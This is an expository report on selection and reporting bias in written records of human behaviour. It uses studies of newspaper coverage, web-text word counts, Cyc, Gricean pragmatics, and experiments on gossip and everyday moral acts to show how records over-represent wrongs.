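# Selection bias in what people record about others

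## How behaviour becomes a record

Selection bias is error that arises because inclusion in the data depends on the thing being studied. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) quotes an older review's example of a study of marital satisfaction in which researchers can question only people who are still married. Written accounts of other people have the same weakness, because people write down only a small part of what others do and do not choose that part at random. Anyone who later uses letters, newspapers, court files or web pages to learn how people behave sees only that part. In this report, a "record" is any lasting trace from which someone might later infer behaviour, whether a text, a log, a file or a recording.

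Selection bias can give a reader a badly wrong idea of how the people in an archive lived, even if every statement in it is true.

### A ladder and a beating

Suppose that on the same day in the same village, a woman returns a neighbour's ladder and a man beats his brother. For either act to reach a historian a century later, someone has to notice it, think it worth telling and tell it. Then someone has to write it down, the paper has to survive, and someone has to collect it.

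In *The Structure of Foreign News*, a study of how events abroad become newspaper stories, Galtung and Ruge (1965) wrote that something is always happening to everybody, even a man asleep, and that culture determines what counts as an event. Returning the ladder happens at a particular moment, but being the sort of neighbour people lend ladders to can go on for twenty years without any one moment to record. Galtung and Ruge made the same point about good and bad news. Bringing up a person takes years and killing one in an accident takes an instant, so the death fits between two issues of a daily paper and the upbringing does not.

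People sometimes fail to notice even a beating. *You do not talk about Fight Club* (Chabris, Weinberger and colleagues, 2011) followed the case of a Boston police officer who ran past a brutal assault while chasing a suspect. Prosecutors charged him with perjury when he claimed not to have seen it. In the experiment, people ran behind a researcher and counted how often the researcher touched their head, while three men staged a fight beside the path. The fight was noticed by 35% of the runners at night, 56% by day, and 72% by day when they had nothing to count. These figures come from *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, which also describes a simulated traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the dashboard. A third of the experienced officers and more than half of the trainees missed the gun. Neither experiment included a dull event for comparison, so they show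 that people can miss shocking events, but not how much more often they miss dull ones.

The beating is more worth telling than the return of the ladder. The neighbour expected the ladder back, and people seldom mention what their listeners would have assumed anyway. According to Galtung and Ruge, an event is more likely to become news if it is sudden, intense, unambiguous, unexpected and bad, and if a named person did it. The beating meets all these criteria. An event that is weak on one criterion can make up for it on another. For example, newspapers report a king's birthday because he is a king, although much of the story would fit anybody's birthday.

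People don't always tell others about an act they think is worth telling. The beating may be less likely to be reported than the ladder at this stage, because the witness may be the man's cousin, afraid of him, or dependent on him for work, while nobody has a reason to keep quiet about the ladder.

Most talk leaves no record. The anthropologist Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, named four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they build narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered. Some events leave traces from the start, in buildings, dead bodies, censuses or diaries, and others leave none. A beating, for example, might be entered in a magistrate's book. Researchers have been able to measure how much public protest reaches print because the police keep their own lists. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996),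 in *Images of Protest*, compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with media coverage, and reported that the media covered a small fraction of them. In the studies that Earl and colleagues reviewed, newspapers reported close to half of all events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, and far fewer in Washington and Minsk. People usually protest in order to be seen, so private conduct is unlikely to be reported more often.

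Paper records survive only if they escape damp, fire and heirs who clear out attics. Researchers then select from what is left. Early researchers on protest found articles through newspaper indexes, so their samples depended on what each indexer thought deserved an entry. Earl and colleagues note that others saved labour by reading only the Monday editions of European papers, which cover weekend marches well but strikes and student protests poorly. Some earlier work had studied only places where disturbances had broken out, which makes it hard to learn why they break out. Similarly, a historian who searches village papers for violence will find violent acts and have no reason to copy out any ordinary ones recorded there.

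### A thousand acts and twenty letters

Suppose the villagers have 1,000 dealings with one another in a year. In 960 of them everyone behaves decently, and in 40 somebody wrongs a neighbour. They mention 20 of the 1,000 in their letters.

| Kind of dealing | Happened | In the letters | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 960 | 12 | 1 in 80 |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 | 1 in 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

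The base rate is how often a kind of act occurs in the population of interest. For wrongs it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The reporting rate is the probability that an act of a given kind ends up in the record. The reporting-rate ratio is one reporting rate divided by another. Here it is 16, so a wrong is 16 times as likely as a decent dealing to get into a letter. A reader who takes the letters for a fair sample will conclude that the villagers wrong each other in 8 out of 20 dealings, or 40%. That is ten times the true rate, even though no letter-writer lied.

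In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, the computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme use "reporting bias" for the possible discrepancy between how things are and how texts describe them. The narrower sense that matters here is the gap between how often people mention something in text and how often it occurs. (In medicine, the phrase means that researchers publish welcome results and hold back the rest.) In the village, the reporting bias is the gap between 8 in 20 and 40 in 1,000. The selection bias is the error the reader makes by counting letters as if they were dealings.

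Leaving out 980 acts would not mislead the reader if the letters recorded wrongs and decent dealings at the same rate. Had the writers mentioned one in 50 of each, the letters would contain about 19 decent dealings and one wrong, and the reader would be close to right about how common wrongs were. Earl and colleagues likewise say that a newspaper covering only 5% of protest events would be no problem if those events were truly representative. A much larger record can still be biased. If the villagers wrote about all 40 wrongs and 460 of the decent dealings, half of all the acts would be recorded, but wrongs would make up 8% of the record, still double their real share.

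Modest differences at each step can produce a ratio of 16. The reporting rate is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the act passed the earlier ones. An act must pass four steps to reach a letter: it must be noticed, judged worth telling, told and written down. If a wrong is twice as likely as a decent dealing to pass each step, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Doublings at two later steps, the paper's survival and its collection by a historian, would raise the ratio to 64. A step that favours decent dealings lowers the ratio. If fear or family loyalty makes a witness half as likely to tell of a wrong as of a decent dealing, instead of twice as likely, the ratio at the letter is 4.

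Galtung and Ruge proposed that reporter, agency, editor and reader all select news by much the same rules, and that each exaggerates whatever made the item newsworthy, so a longer chain means more selection and more distortion. They assumed that people in general do the same when they report something. This was a hypothesis, and they acknowledged that they had no baseline of what had really happened to test it against. *International News*, a later article in the same journal, argued that most tests of the theory had neglected data from outside the media and that the theory might be impossible to disprove. Biases that point the same way at every step will compound, but measurement is needed to show whether they do point the same way and how large they are.

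Assessing selection bias requires independent evidence about the whole population of events, as Earl and colleagues note in a footnote. Readers could not work out the full totals of 960 and 40 from the 12 and 8 in the villagers' letters alone. For protests, police lists provide such independent evidence, though official lists also have gaps.

### Wrong people, wrong acts, false accounts

A record can mislead because of the people it leaves out. Cyc is a long-running project to give a computer common-sense knowledge by entering it by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, quoted by Gordon and Van Durme, recalled that the system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its database were. This could happen even if every entry was accurate, since nobody had entered ordinary people such as farmhands.

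A record can also cover the right people but the wrong acts. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, by the count that Gordon and Van Durme use. Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed more than 600 times as often. But in roughly a trillion words of web text from about that time, they found phrases for a plane crash or accident 603,933 times and for a motorcycle crash or accident 269,158 times. These numbers do not give reporting rates, because a single air disaster can fill thousands of pages and the web is not confined to one country or year. Still, someone who judged the two dangers by how often they are mentioned would wrongly conclude that plane crashes were more common.

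News of riots shows the same fault at the level of single events. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) compares the civil disorders of 1968 and 1969 recorded by newspapers across the United States with those covered by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Together, the two newspapers covered fewer than half. Coverage depended on the intensity of the disorder, its distance and the size of the city, among other things. The gap may be wider, since the larger set also omits disorders that no local newspaper reported.

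A record can be biased in which people it covers or in which of their acts it includes, and either fault can occur without the other. A bishop who noted down every hour of his day for forty years would leave an excellent sample of his own acts, but the record would cover only one person. A police register can cover a whole town but include only people's offences.

Misreporting is a false or distorted account of an act, whereas selection leaves some acts with no account at all. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. A program that accepts claims that appear often enough will encounter this one often. Better sampling would not fix the problem, because even a collection of every page ever written would contain the false claim. Checking the claim would correct the error, but checking does not correct for selection. An investigator could verify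 all twenty village letters and still put the rate of wrongs at 40%.

Researchers who study protest make the same distinction, between selection bias and description bias, and their findings suggest that selection bias is the greater concern in newspapers. Earl and colleagues conclude that when a newspaper reports a protest, it gets the who, what, when and where mostly right, and that its most common fault with these facts is omission. They add that researchers have studied description bias much less than selection bias, so the comparison is tentative. Omissions also blur the distinction a little. A story that reports the arrests but leaves out what the marchers wanted contains nothing false. The omission belongs with selection bias because the writer has selected among the facts of one event, as a newspaper selects among events.

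### Writing about someone else

An account of another person is selective in two ways. The writer sees only some of what the person does, and records only some of what he sees. Someone writing about himself makes only the second selection, because he was present at everything he did, though he may hide what shames him and play up the rest. A man writing about his neighbour sees only what happens in a few places, such as over the fence or at the shop counter. Even a perfect correction for what he chose to record would describe only the neighbour's behaviour in those places, and more witnesses in the same places would add little.

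People also write about others to warn, to amuse, to settle a score, to recommend someone for a post or to honour the dead, and each purpose leads them to record different acts. The nearest evidence in the protest literature is a warning from Earl and colleagues that newspaper accounts may be especially prone to error when the details come from the authorities or from participants, since both often have a stake in how the event looks. That stake presumably also affects which events they tell reporters about.

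An outsider also sees the act without its purpose. Trouillot points out that workers who are all absent are not necessarily on strike, even if they decided on it together, because they might have agreed to stay at home if more than ten inches of snow fell. It is a strike only if the workers think that they are striking. A foreman's note that nobody came to work would be true in both cases, so it would not show whether there had been a strike.

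Readers can draw two kinds of inference from the foreman's book. The first is about behaviour, and estimates how often people did something from what others wrote about them. The village reader tried this and got 40%, but he didn't know the reporting rates. The second is about preferences, and infers what people wanted from what they did, or from what someone wrote or said about it. This is difficult even when the acts are fully known. The woman may have returned the ladder because she is honest, because she feared gossip, or because it was in her way. When the only evidence of the acts is what others wrote, any error in the first inference carries over into the second. Someone who believes that these villagers wrong each other in two dealings out of five, and asks what such people must want, is trying to explain wrongs that mostly never happened.

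## Why ordinary behaviour goes unmentioned

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of why people leave out what their listeners already assume, such as that a borrowed ladder was returned. Grice, a philosopher of language, treated conversation as a joint activity, like two people mending a car. If one of them needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, not two or six. Under Grice's maxims of quantity, a speaker should likewise give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

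How much a remark informs someone depends on what they already believe. In information theory, which Grice did not use, news of an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. Of the villagers' 1,000 dealings, 96% were decent. To someone who knows that, news of one decent dealing conveys about 0.06 bits and news of a wrong about 4.6 bits, nearly eighty times as much. This implies a bias towards mentioning wrongs, but not that people mention them eighty times as often, because neither Grice nor the formula specifies how much extra information raises the chance of a mention.

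Grice wasn't sure he needed a maxim against giving too much information, since doing so might merely waste time and a maxim of relevance might rule it out anyway. But he also saw that extra information can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. That is true of almost everyone who works in a bank, yet A may wonder whether B thinks the friend is likely to steal, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Similarly, if the neighbour wrote that the woman had brought the ladder back, his readers might suspect that she often kept what she borrowed. A considerate writer could leave it out for her sake, even though he has no reason to be afraid of mentioning it, as a witness to the beating might.

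How much information an exchange requires depends on its purpose. A man who rents out ladders writes down every return because his records would be useless otherwise. Photo captions show the effect of purpose well because anyone can compare them with the pictures. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines captions used to train programs on images and text. It points out that people are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. In one huge collection of web captions, an estimated 0.1% described where one thing was in relation to another, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. Different instructions for the same photographs produced two to three times as many counts and positions, which the original task had given people no reason to mention.

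Experiments with retold stories come closer to accounts of behaviour. Brown and Dell found in 1987 that English speakers describing an action are more likely to name the tool if it is unusual for the job. For example, someone retelling a story might leave out a knife used to cut bread but would probably mention a sword. *Pragmatic and Linguistic Constraints on Message Formulation* describes a repeat of the experiment, in which 20 users of English and 20 users of American Sign Language each read and retold 20 short stories. The signers were more explicit, and the tool's importance seemed to affect what they included more than it did for the English users. The participants had read everything that happened, so they didn't leave out details because they had missed the event.

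### What Cyc had to be told

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, defined common sense as the knowledge an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. On this definition, a program could take in a whole encyclopedia and still have no common sense, so they set out to enter that knowledge by hand into Cyc, their store of common sense.

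In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a report for the *Los Angeles Times*, Hiltzik (2001) wrote that after 17 years Cyc had taken an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million to build, and held more than 1.4 million assertions. He wrote that a program without this kind of everyday knowledge would probably diagnose a rusting car with measles, even if it contained a great deal of information about human disease.

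People typed in Cyc's knowledge by hand, but it was still subject to selection, and Cyc inferred from it that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Someone adding historical figures to a database will think of Napoleon, but is unlikely to add that nearly all of his contemporaries were obscure, because anyone who might read the entry already knows that. Cyc's conclusion was reasonable given that it had only the entries.

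### Murders, hugs and spleens

Even unexpected things often go unmentioned, so expectation can't be the whole explanation. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also feel pressure to be interesting, which they call a psychological or social pressure more than a rule of language. They say people talk about some topics because they find them interesting, however common or rare those topics are.

To show the two pressures at work, Gordon and Van Durme counted other phrases in the same trillion words of web text that they had searched for mentions of crashes. They compared these counts with results from Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may hug a person". Its sources included newspapers, novels, Wikipedia and blogs. Such programs usually rely on the idea that claims that appear more often are more likely to be true. This sometimes works, as when Knext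 extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the reverse 126 times. Counts for everyday human matters were much less reliable.

| Word or phrase | Web text | Knext |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| eye(s), after "his", "her", "my" or "your" | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
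| spleen, after the same words | 47,216 | 1,568 |

In the web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed" and more than four times as often as "hugged". "Was late" outnumbers "was on time" by 15 to 1. Mentions of eyes outnumber mentions of spleens by about 390 to 1, although nearly everyone has a spleen. "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times.

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what gets mentioned. They illustrated them with examples and did not test them one by one.

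The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a remark. People don't normally describe someone as "the man with two legs", or say that they paid for a book and then owned it. They do say that they crashed the car and it was totalled, because a crash might have done less damage. What people expect also depends on what the speaker has just said. Someone who calls a man a Canadian citizen is unlikely to add that he was born in Canada, but may well mention his birthplace if it was Egypt.

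The next hypothesis works in the opposite direction, with people mentioning what they value even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire in California give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but not the number of chipmunks killed. People also mention hair colour when describing someone they have met, even if the hair is brown. The web text mentions brown hair more often than red (594,997 times to 382,989), but redheads are so much rarer that red hair must still have the higher reporting rate. The village letters had the same pattern, with 12 decent dealings and 8 wrongs, so a reader can't tell which kind of act is under-reported from which appears less often.

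Unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but few people would report it. What gets over-reported also varies by genre. Sports pages, for example, over-report matches. People also almost never state the knowledge they need to understand one another. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include that people can't walk through walls and that they do things for reasons, such as to get food or pleasure or to avoid suffering. Someone learning about motives from text would therefore find the most basic ones stated least often.

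### How much the counts prove

These figures count words, and a single murder can produce thousands of them. Newspapers cover the arrest, the trial and the appeal, websites copy the stories, and crime novels add murders that never happened. A hug might get one sentence in one blog. Suppose that every real murder accounts for 1,000 uses of "murdered" and every hug for one use of "hugged". The web text would then represent about 2,800 murders and 610,000 hugs, or one murder for every 215 hugs. At that rate, a family that hugged once a day would have a murder about every seven months. Murder is therefore still greatly over-represented, even after a very generous allowance for retelling.

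A more awkward problem is that the same behaviour can be worded in several ways, and the same word can have several meanings. "Breathed" is only one way to write about breathing, and in novels it can mean "whispered". "Hug" can describe a road that follows a coastline. "Was late" can describe the hour, while a punctual person may have "arrived at nine". When Kamath and colleagues searched web captions for counting words, 8.8% matched, but after reading samples they estimated that only 1.7% gave a count of something in the picture. Gordon and Van Durme report no similar check for their web counts. Knext's figures cover only claims about people, which helps with lateness, and there the gap is even wider, at 31,168 to 14.

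Knext, however, extracted "breathed" more than twice as often as "murdered". Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences partly to filtering, since the program discarded any claim about murder that did not include a victim. That explanation is fair, but it means the ranking depends on how the counting program was built, so it would be unwise to rely much on a count that puts murder ahead of breathing.

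Gordon and Van Durme also chose which words to show. In the same list, "spoke" has 11.6 million mentions, about four times as many as "murdered", and "laughed" has 3.9 million. So people do write a lot about ordinary behaviour. They meant the list to show that the bias exists, and it can't establish how common the bias is across human conduct. As Gordon and Van Durme acknowledge, that would take real frequencies for the whole range of events, and they had official figures only for vehicle crashes.

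The race counts hold up best because we know that in most races the winners can't outnumber the losers. Retelling is also a weak objection here, since the winner and the losers were in the same race, and a writer who repeats only the winner's name is doing what the hypothesis predicts. Some losers might be described in other words, such as "came third". But Gordon and Van Durme also searched for people who ran in, entered, took part in or participated in the race, and found 22,512 mentions, about a third as many as for winning, even though every winner had also taken part.

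The spleens are good evidence for the narrower point that the number of mentions reflects how often a subject comes up. A reader who takes that number as a measure of how many people have the thing will be badly wrong. People mention their eyes because they do things with them, and few of those 18 million phrases were written to inform anyone that people have eyes. More mentions also didn't make Knext's claims much more reliable. In an earlier test of 480 claims, people rated those the program had found at least twice above those it had found once, but further repetition made almost no difference.

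The number of times something is mentioned is a poor guide to how often it happens, and the error can be enormous. Counts of mentions do not provide a reporting-rate ratio for murder or lateness that could be used to correct a record. Finding out whether language models inherit the error would require testing the models themselves.

### How the unsaid gets out

People still reveal what they take for granted while talking about something else. Someone who says "Both my legs hurt" is complaining about pain, but also presupposes that they have two legs. A speaker who says "I forgot the money to buy groceries" takes it for granted that people use money to buy things. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such presuppositions, which are beliefs that a speaker expects the listener to share.

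Disappointed expectations are just as useful. Someone who says "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows by saying "but" that dropped glasses often break. A remark that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" is less informative, since it suggests only that pencils are not always blue. Phrases that identify someone or something in passing, such as "the man I met yesterday", also mention ordinary events, but the same bias affects them. Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

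Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used written remarks to estimate how often people do everyday things. Direct statements of frequency were of limited help because writers tend to use words like "daily" for extraordinary events, such as clashes between students and security forces that were reported to occur almost daily. A remark like "Bob hasn't slept in two days" is more informative about ordinary life. Nobody bothers to say that Bob hasn't slept in two hours, so two days must be unusually long, and people must normally sleep more often than that.

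Their program started from Knext's claims about people and kept those that seemed to describe regular events. It then searched newspapers, books, blogs and other texts for three kinds of clue:

- explicit frequencies, such as "every week" or "his daily bread";
- disappointed expectations, such as "hadn't slept in days", which suggest that people do the thing at least that often;
- mentions of the last or next time, such as "he walked the dog yesterday", which suggest that people do it no more often than that. Someone who showers every day would not say "I took a shower last year".

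For each kind of clue, the program chose one of five frequencies, from hourly to yearly. It made some allowance for exaggeration. For disappointed expectations, it started with hourly and moved to a longer interval only if that interval had at least two-thirds as many matches. For example, if 60 writers complained of days without sleep and 20 of weeks, it would stay with days, because 20 is less than two-thirds of 60. It then took the two best-supported frequencies and chose the higher one if they were far apart and the lower one otherwise.

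Two judges rated 200 of the results on a scale from 1 (agreement that the claim was reasonable) to 5 (disagreement). Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. When the program answered "daily" to everything, the averages on a sample of 100 were 3.06 and 3.51. The method clearly did better than that, but it also missed many regular activities. Of 100 activities it had classed as not regular, the judges thought about 30 could reasonably count as regular. Gordon and Schubert released frequencies for 10,000 claims.

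The results apply only to people who do a given activity. For example, one result is that someone who regularly drives taxis tends to do so daily or several times a week, but this doesn't show how many people drive taxis. The judges compared the results with their own sense of what is normal, and nobody checked them against a record of what people actually did.

Remarks about how people treat each other are also harder to interpret, because an expectation can be a prediction or a demand. If a villager writes that the milk didn't come on Tuesday, that is good evidence that it came on most other days. If he writes that his brother didn't even thank him, he may mean that his brother usually does, that people in general do, or only that they should. His complaint therefore doesn't show whether saying thank you was common or rare in his village.

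## Which acts of other people get passed on

If people prefer to pass on bad news about each other, they will repeat a complaint that a brother didn't say thank you more often than a remark that he did. Researchers have tested this by asking people at random moments what they have just heard, by recording their conversations, and by asking which stories they would repeat. In each case, people shared, or said they would share, bad behaviour more often than good, but the ratio ranged from about two and a half to one to nearly even.

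### Wrongs heard about and wrongs seen

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on smartphones at five random moments a day for three days. This method, called experience sampling, keeps participants from choosing which moments to report. At each signal, they said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act. They could also answer "none of the above". They decided for themselves what counted as moral. The good deeds they reported included giving a sandwich to a homeless person, and the bad ones included smoking in a car full of children.

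The participants sent in 13,240 reports. A moral act appeared in 15.3% of them and an immoral act in 13.6%, but the balance depended on how participants knew about the act. They were more likely to report doing good than doing wrong, and more likely to report being treated well than badly. But they were more than twice as likely to learn of an immoral act as of a moral one. *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news report on the study, gives the ratios as about three good deeds to one bad among people's own acts, and about two and a half bad to one good among the acts they heard about. The psychologist Jesse Graham, quoted by Pacific Standard, wrote that moral life consists largely of "noting one's own good deeds, and gossiping about the bad deeds of others".

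Calculating a reporting-rate ratio from these two figures requires assuming that people's accounts of themselves are accurate. The ratio of bad to good among the acts people hear about equals the true ratio multiplied by the reporting-rate ratio. If the accounts are accurate, there is one wrong for every three good deeds. People hear about 2.5 wrongs for every good deed, so a wrong must be 7.5 times as likely as a good deed to be heard about (7.5 × 1/3 = 2.5).

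But people have a motive for leaving out their own misdeeds, and they may not notice all of them. The driver who smoked in a car full of children may not have thought he was doing anything wrong. Suppose the participants did as much wrong as good, but reported every good deed and only one misdeed in three. They would have given the same answers, but the reporting-rate ratio would be 2.5 instead of 7.5.

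Participants' reports of what other people did to them are a better check, because someone who has been cheated has less reason to hide it than the cheat does. Victims are also unlikely to have forgotten, since being the target of an act affected people's happiness more than committing, witnessing or hearing about one. Participants still reported more good treatment than bad. But people may behave better towards someone who is present than they do otherwise, so this doesn't establish how common wrongs are in general.

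Witnessed acts avoid both problems, because a bystander is neither the culprit nor the person the culprit might want to please. Hofmann and colleagues don't mention witnessed acts among the kinds that leaned towards good or those that leaned towards bad. If the acts people see are roughly balanced, that again points to a ratio nearer 2.5 than 7.5. But bystanders also miss things, and a shouting match is easier to notice than a quietly kept promise.

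The 2.5 ratio describes what a typical person hears, not the chance that a particular wrong will be told to anyone. "Learned about" covered the media as well as gossip, and a murder in another state can reach thousands of people while a thousand local kindnesses reach one person each.

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Punishment in Everyday Life*, reused the same data to study when people want offenders punished. Of the 1,360 immoral acts by others that participants reported, they had been the target of 165, had witnessed 317 and had only learned about the other 878, so almost two-thirds of the reports were second-hand.

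Participants rated these acts 2.23 on average for wrongness, out of a maximum of 3. Either small wrongs are surprisingly rare or, more plausibly, people didn't think of them when the phone buzzed. Participants also wanted harsher punishment for acts they had heard about than for acts they had witnessed (2.92 against 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 6), even after the analysis allowed for how wrong they thought the act was and who had done it. The data fit two explanations. People may choose to tell others about the acts that most call for punishment, or they may leave out circumstances that a bystander would have seen, such as that the man who pushed in was trying to catch his child.

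The acts people learn about also depend on the company they keep. Religious participants reported committing immoral acts about as often as nonreligious ones did, but they learned about fewer immoral acts by others. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that religious people may be selective about what they expose themselves to. Liberals more often mentioned fairness, honesty and freedom from oppression, while conservatives more often mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity. These political differences were modest, but they mean that neighbors might record different wrongs.

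Leaving aside acts that people had only heard about, 64.3% took place in public and 23.4% in participants' own homes, and the balance of good and bad acts was about the same in each setting. A neighbour who sees only what happens in the street misses many acts, but this evidence suggests that his limited view alone wouldn't give him the wrong balance.

### What a recorder picks up

Asking people about right and wrong by phone several times a day may make them look for examples. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* compares people's impressions of their conversations with the conversations themselves. Participants thought that 20% to 30% of everyday talk had moral content. The figure was 4.7% in random snippets of recorded conversation and 2.2% in private Facebook posts.

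These low figures don't contradict Hofmann and colleagues, whose participants reported a moral or immoral act on 28.9% of occasions. Each occasion covered an hour, so one brief rude act was enough for an hour of otherwise ordinary talk to count. But the low figures do suggest that people remember rude acts better than ordinary talk when they judge what they talk about.

In *Who Gossips and How in Everyday Life?* (2019), the psychologists Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan studied talk about absent people, using recordings of 467 people from five studies. Each person wore a device that recorded about a tenth of what they said, at intervals through the day. Research assistants counted any talk about someone who wasn't there as gossip, even if it was kind or dull. By this definition, people gossiped for an average of 52 minutes a day, or about 14% of their conversation.

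Of the 4,003 instances of gossip, 604 were negative, 376 were positive and 3,023, about three-quarters, were neutral. The university's press release, *UC Riverside study busts myths about gossip* (Warren, 2019), describes negative gossip as twice as common as positive gossip, but the ratio in its own figures is 1.6. If the instances were all about the same length, the average person spent 8 minutes a day speaking ill of absent people, 5 minutes speaking well of them and 39 minutes talking about them neutrally.

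Most of this talk was about people the speakers knew, with 3,292 instances about acquaintances and 369 about celebrities. Robbins told Sanford in *Do Tell!*, a university magazine interview, that the most common topic was social information, such as someone's relationships or circumstances. Physical appearance and achievement came a distant second and third. Someone who heard all of this talk would therefore learn much more about who was visiting whom than about who had behaved badly.

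However, the assistants coded the tone of the talk rather than whether the act was good or bad. "He's been arrested" might count as neutral if the speaker passed no judgement, even though an arrest is bad news. This is one reason not to treat the 1.6 in the recordings and the 2.5 in Hofmann's study as measurements of the same thing. Another is that Hofmann's participants could hear about strangers in the news, while these speakers mostly talked about people they knew.

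The device might also have made people more careful. Robbins told Sanford that nobody can know what participants talk about when they aren't wearing it. But the device doesn't show when it is recording, and most people say afterwards that they forgot about it. Participants typically wore it over a weekend, so it may have missed some of what they said about their colleagues.

Most of this mild talk is lost, and what people write down could look much harsher even if they have no preference for bad news. Suppose people write down one in ten of the judgements in these recordings, good or bad, but only one in a hundred of the neutral remarks. The record would then contain about 60 negative remarks, 38 positive ones and 30 neutral ones. Negative remarks would make up 47% of the record instead of 15%, although there would still be 1.6 of them for every positive one. These rates are invented, but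 people do seem less likely to write down neutral remarks.

### Asking the gossips

People's own reports of such talk give a different picture. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days. They asked whether participants had given or received information about an absent person since the last message and, if so, had them describe the most recent occasion. They avoided the word "gossip" because it might make people think of something nasty. The participants described 5,284 exchanges and rated 35.9% of them as negative, 32.6% as positive and 31.5% as neutral.

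Negative talk was thus only 1.1 times as common as positive talk, and neutral talk made up less than a third of the total, against three-quarters in the recordings. The studies differed in both population and method. Participants rated the talk on a seven-point scale and only the exact midpoint counted as neutral, so a slightly flattering remark counted as positive. They also had to remember the exchange, and a neutral remark such as "she's on the late shift this week" is easier to forget than it is for a research assistant to miss on a recording.

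Ratings of tone are also fairly uncertain. Dores Cruz and colleagues used a program to score how positive or negative the participants' descriptions were, and its scores agreed only slightly or moderately with the participants' own ratings.

Dores Cruz and colleagues also asked whether the person discussed had broken a social norm or rule. This was true in 14.8% of the exchanges, but 35.9% were negative, so many negative exchanges were about someone who had not broken a rule. Speakers might have been discussing that person's incompetence or bad luck. A historian who counted every unflattering remark as evidence of misconduct would therefore overestimate how often people talked about misconduct.

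### Bad, or only unusual?

Wrongs are probably rarer than decent acts in most places, and their rarity alone could make them prominent in gossip, even if people didn't care whether an act was good or bad. To separate the effect of rarity from that of badness, an experiment has to compare good and bad acts that are about equally unusual.

*How 'who someone is' and 'what they did' influences gossiping about them* comes close to that comparison. Participants considered good and bad scenarios involving celebrities, members of their own group and members of other groups. The good and bad scenarios had similar rarity ratings. Participants spread the bad ones 50.76% of the time and the good ones 48.41%. They gossiped most about celebrities, slightly less about their own group and much less about outsiders.

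The negative scenarios were rated less interesting than the positive ones, so the small gap in people's willingness to share them may understate the effect of badness. Choosing whether to spread a scenario in a study also carries less risk than telling a colleague about the boss. Still, when bad acts were no rarer than good ones, people were only slightly keener to pass them on. Much of the focus on wrongs in ordinary gossip may therefore come from their rarity.

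The measurements so far are easier to compare side by side.

| What the researchers counted | Bad for every 1 good |
|---|---|
| Acts people said they had done themselves | about 0.3 |
| Acts people had learned about | about 2.5 |
| Tone of recorded talk about absent people | 1.6 |
| Tone of such talk, as the talkers rated it | 1.1 |
| Rate of spreading scenarios of similar rarity | 1.05 |

Only the last row compares the rates at which people pass on a given good or bad act, so it comes closest to a reporting-rate ratio. The other rows also depend on how many good and bad acts there were to report. If people did three good deeds for every bad one and gossiped about both at the same rate, gossip would contain about 0.3 bad acts for every good one. A figure of 1.1 would then mean that people passed on bad acts at more than three times the rate of good ones. If good and bad acts were equally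 common, the same figure would mean that they passed on bad acts at only 1.1 times the rate of good ones.

### Down the line

Some stories pass through several people before anyone writes them down. Psychologists study what survives by using transmission chains, which *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes as passing information along a line of participants. The first person receives the original material and recalls it, and each later person receives only the previous person's version. Because the experimenter knows the original, they can see exactly what went missing at each step, which is rarely possible with a real rumour.

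Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, ran two transmission-chain experiments. Each chain contained only men or only women, and the researchers counted how many of the original statements each participant recalled correctly. The first experiment compared gossip, defined as information about intense relationships between other people, with equivalent material about one individual's behaviour or the physical environment. Participants passed on more of the gossip, and more accurately.

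The second experiment controlled for the possibility that the gossip had survived better only because it made a more connected story. The gossip still survived better than the material without social content, but accounts of everyday dealings between people survived just as well as the gossip. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar concluded that people favour information about social interactions in general, not gossip in particular.

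By this reasoning, the return of the ladder should survive retelling about as well as an affair, and both should survive better than an account of a man mending his own roof. A record made from hearsay would then under-represent what people do alone, even if that took up most of their day.

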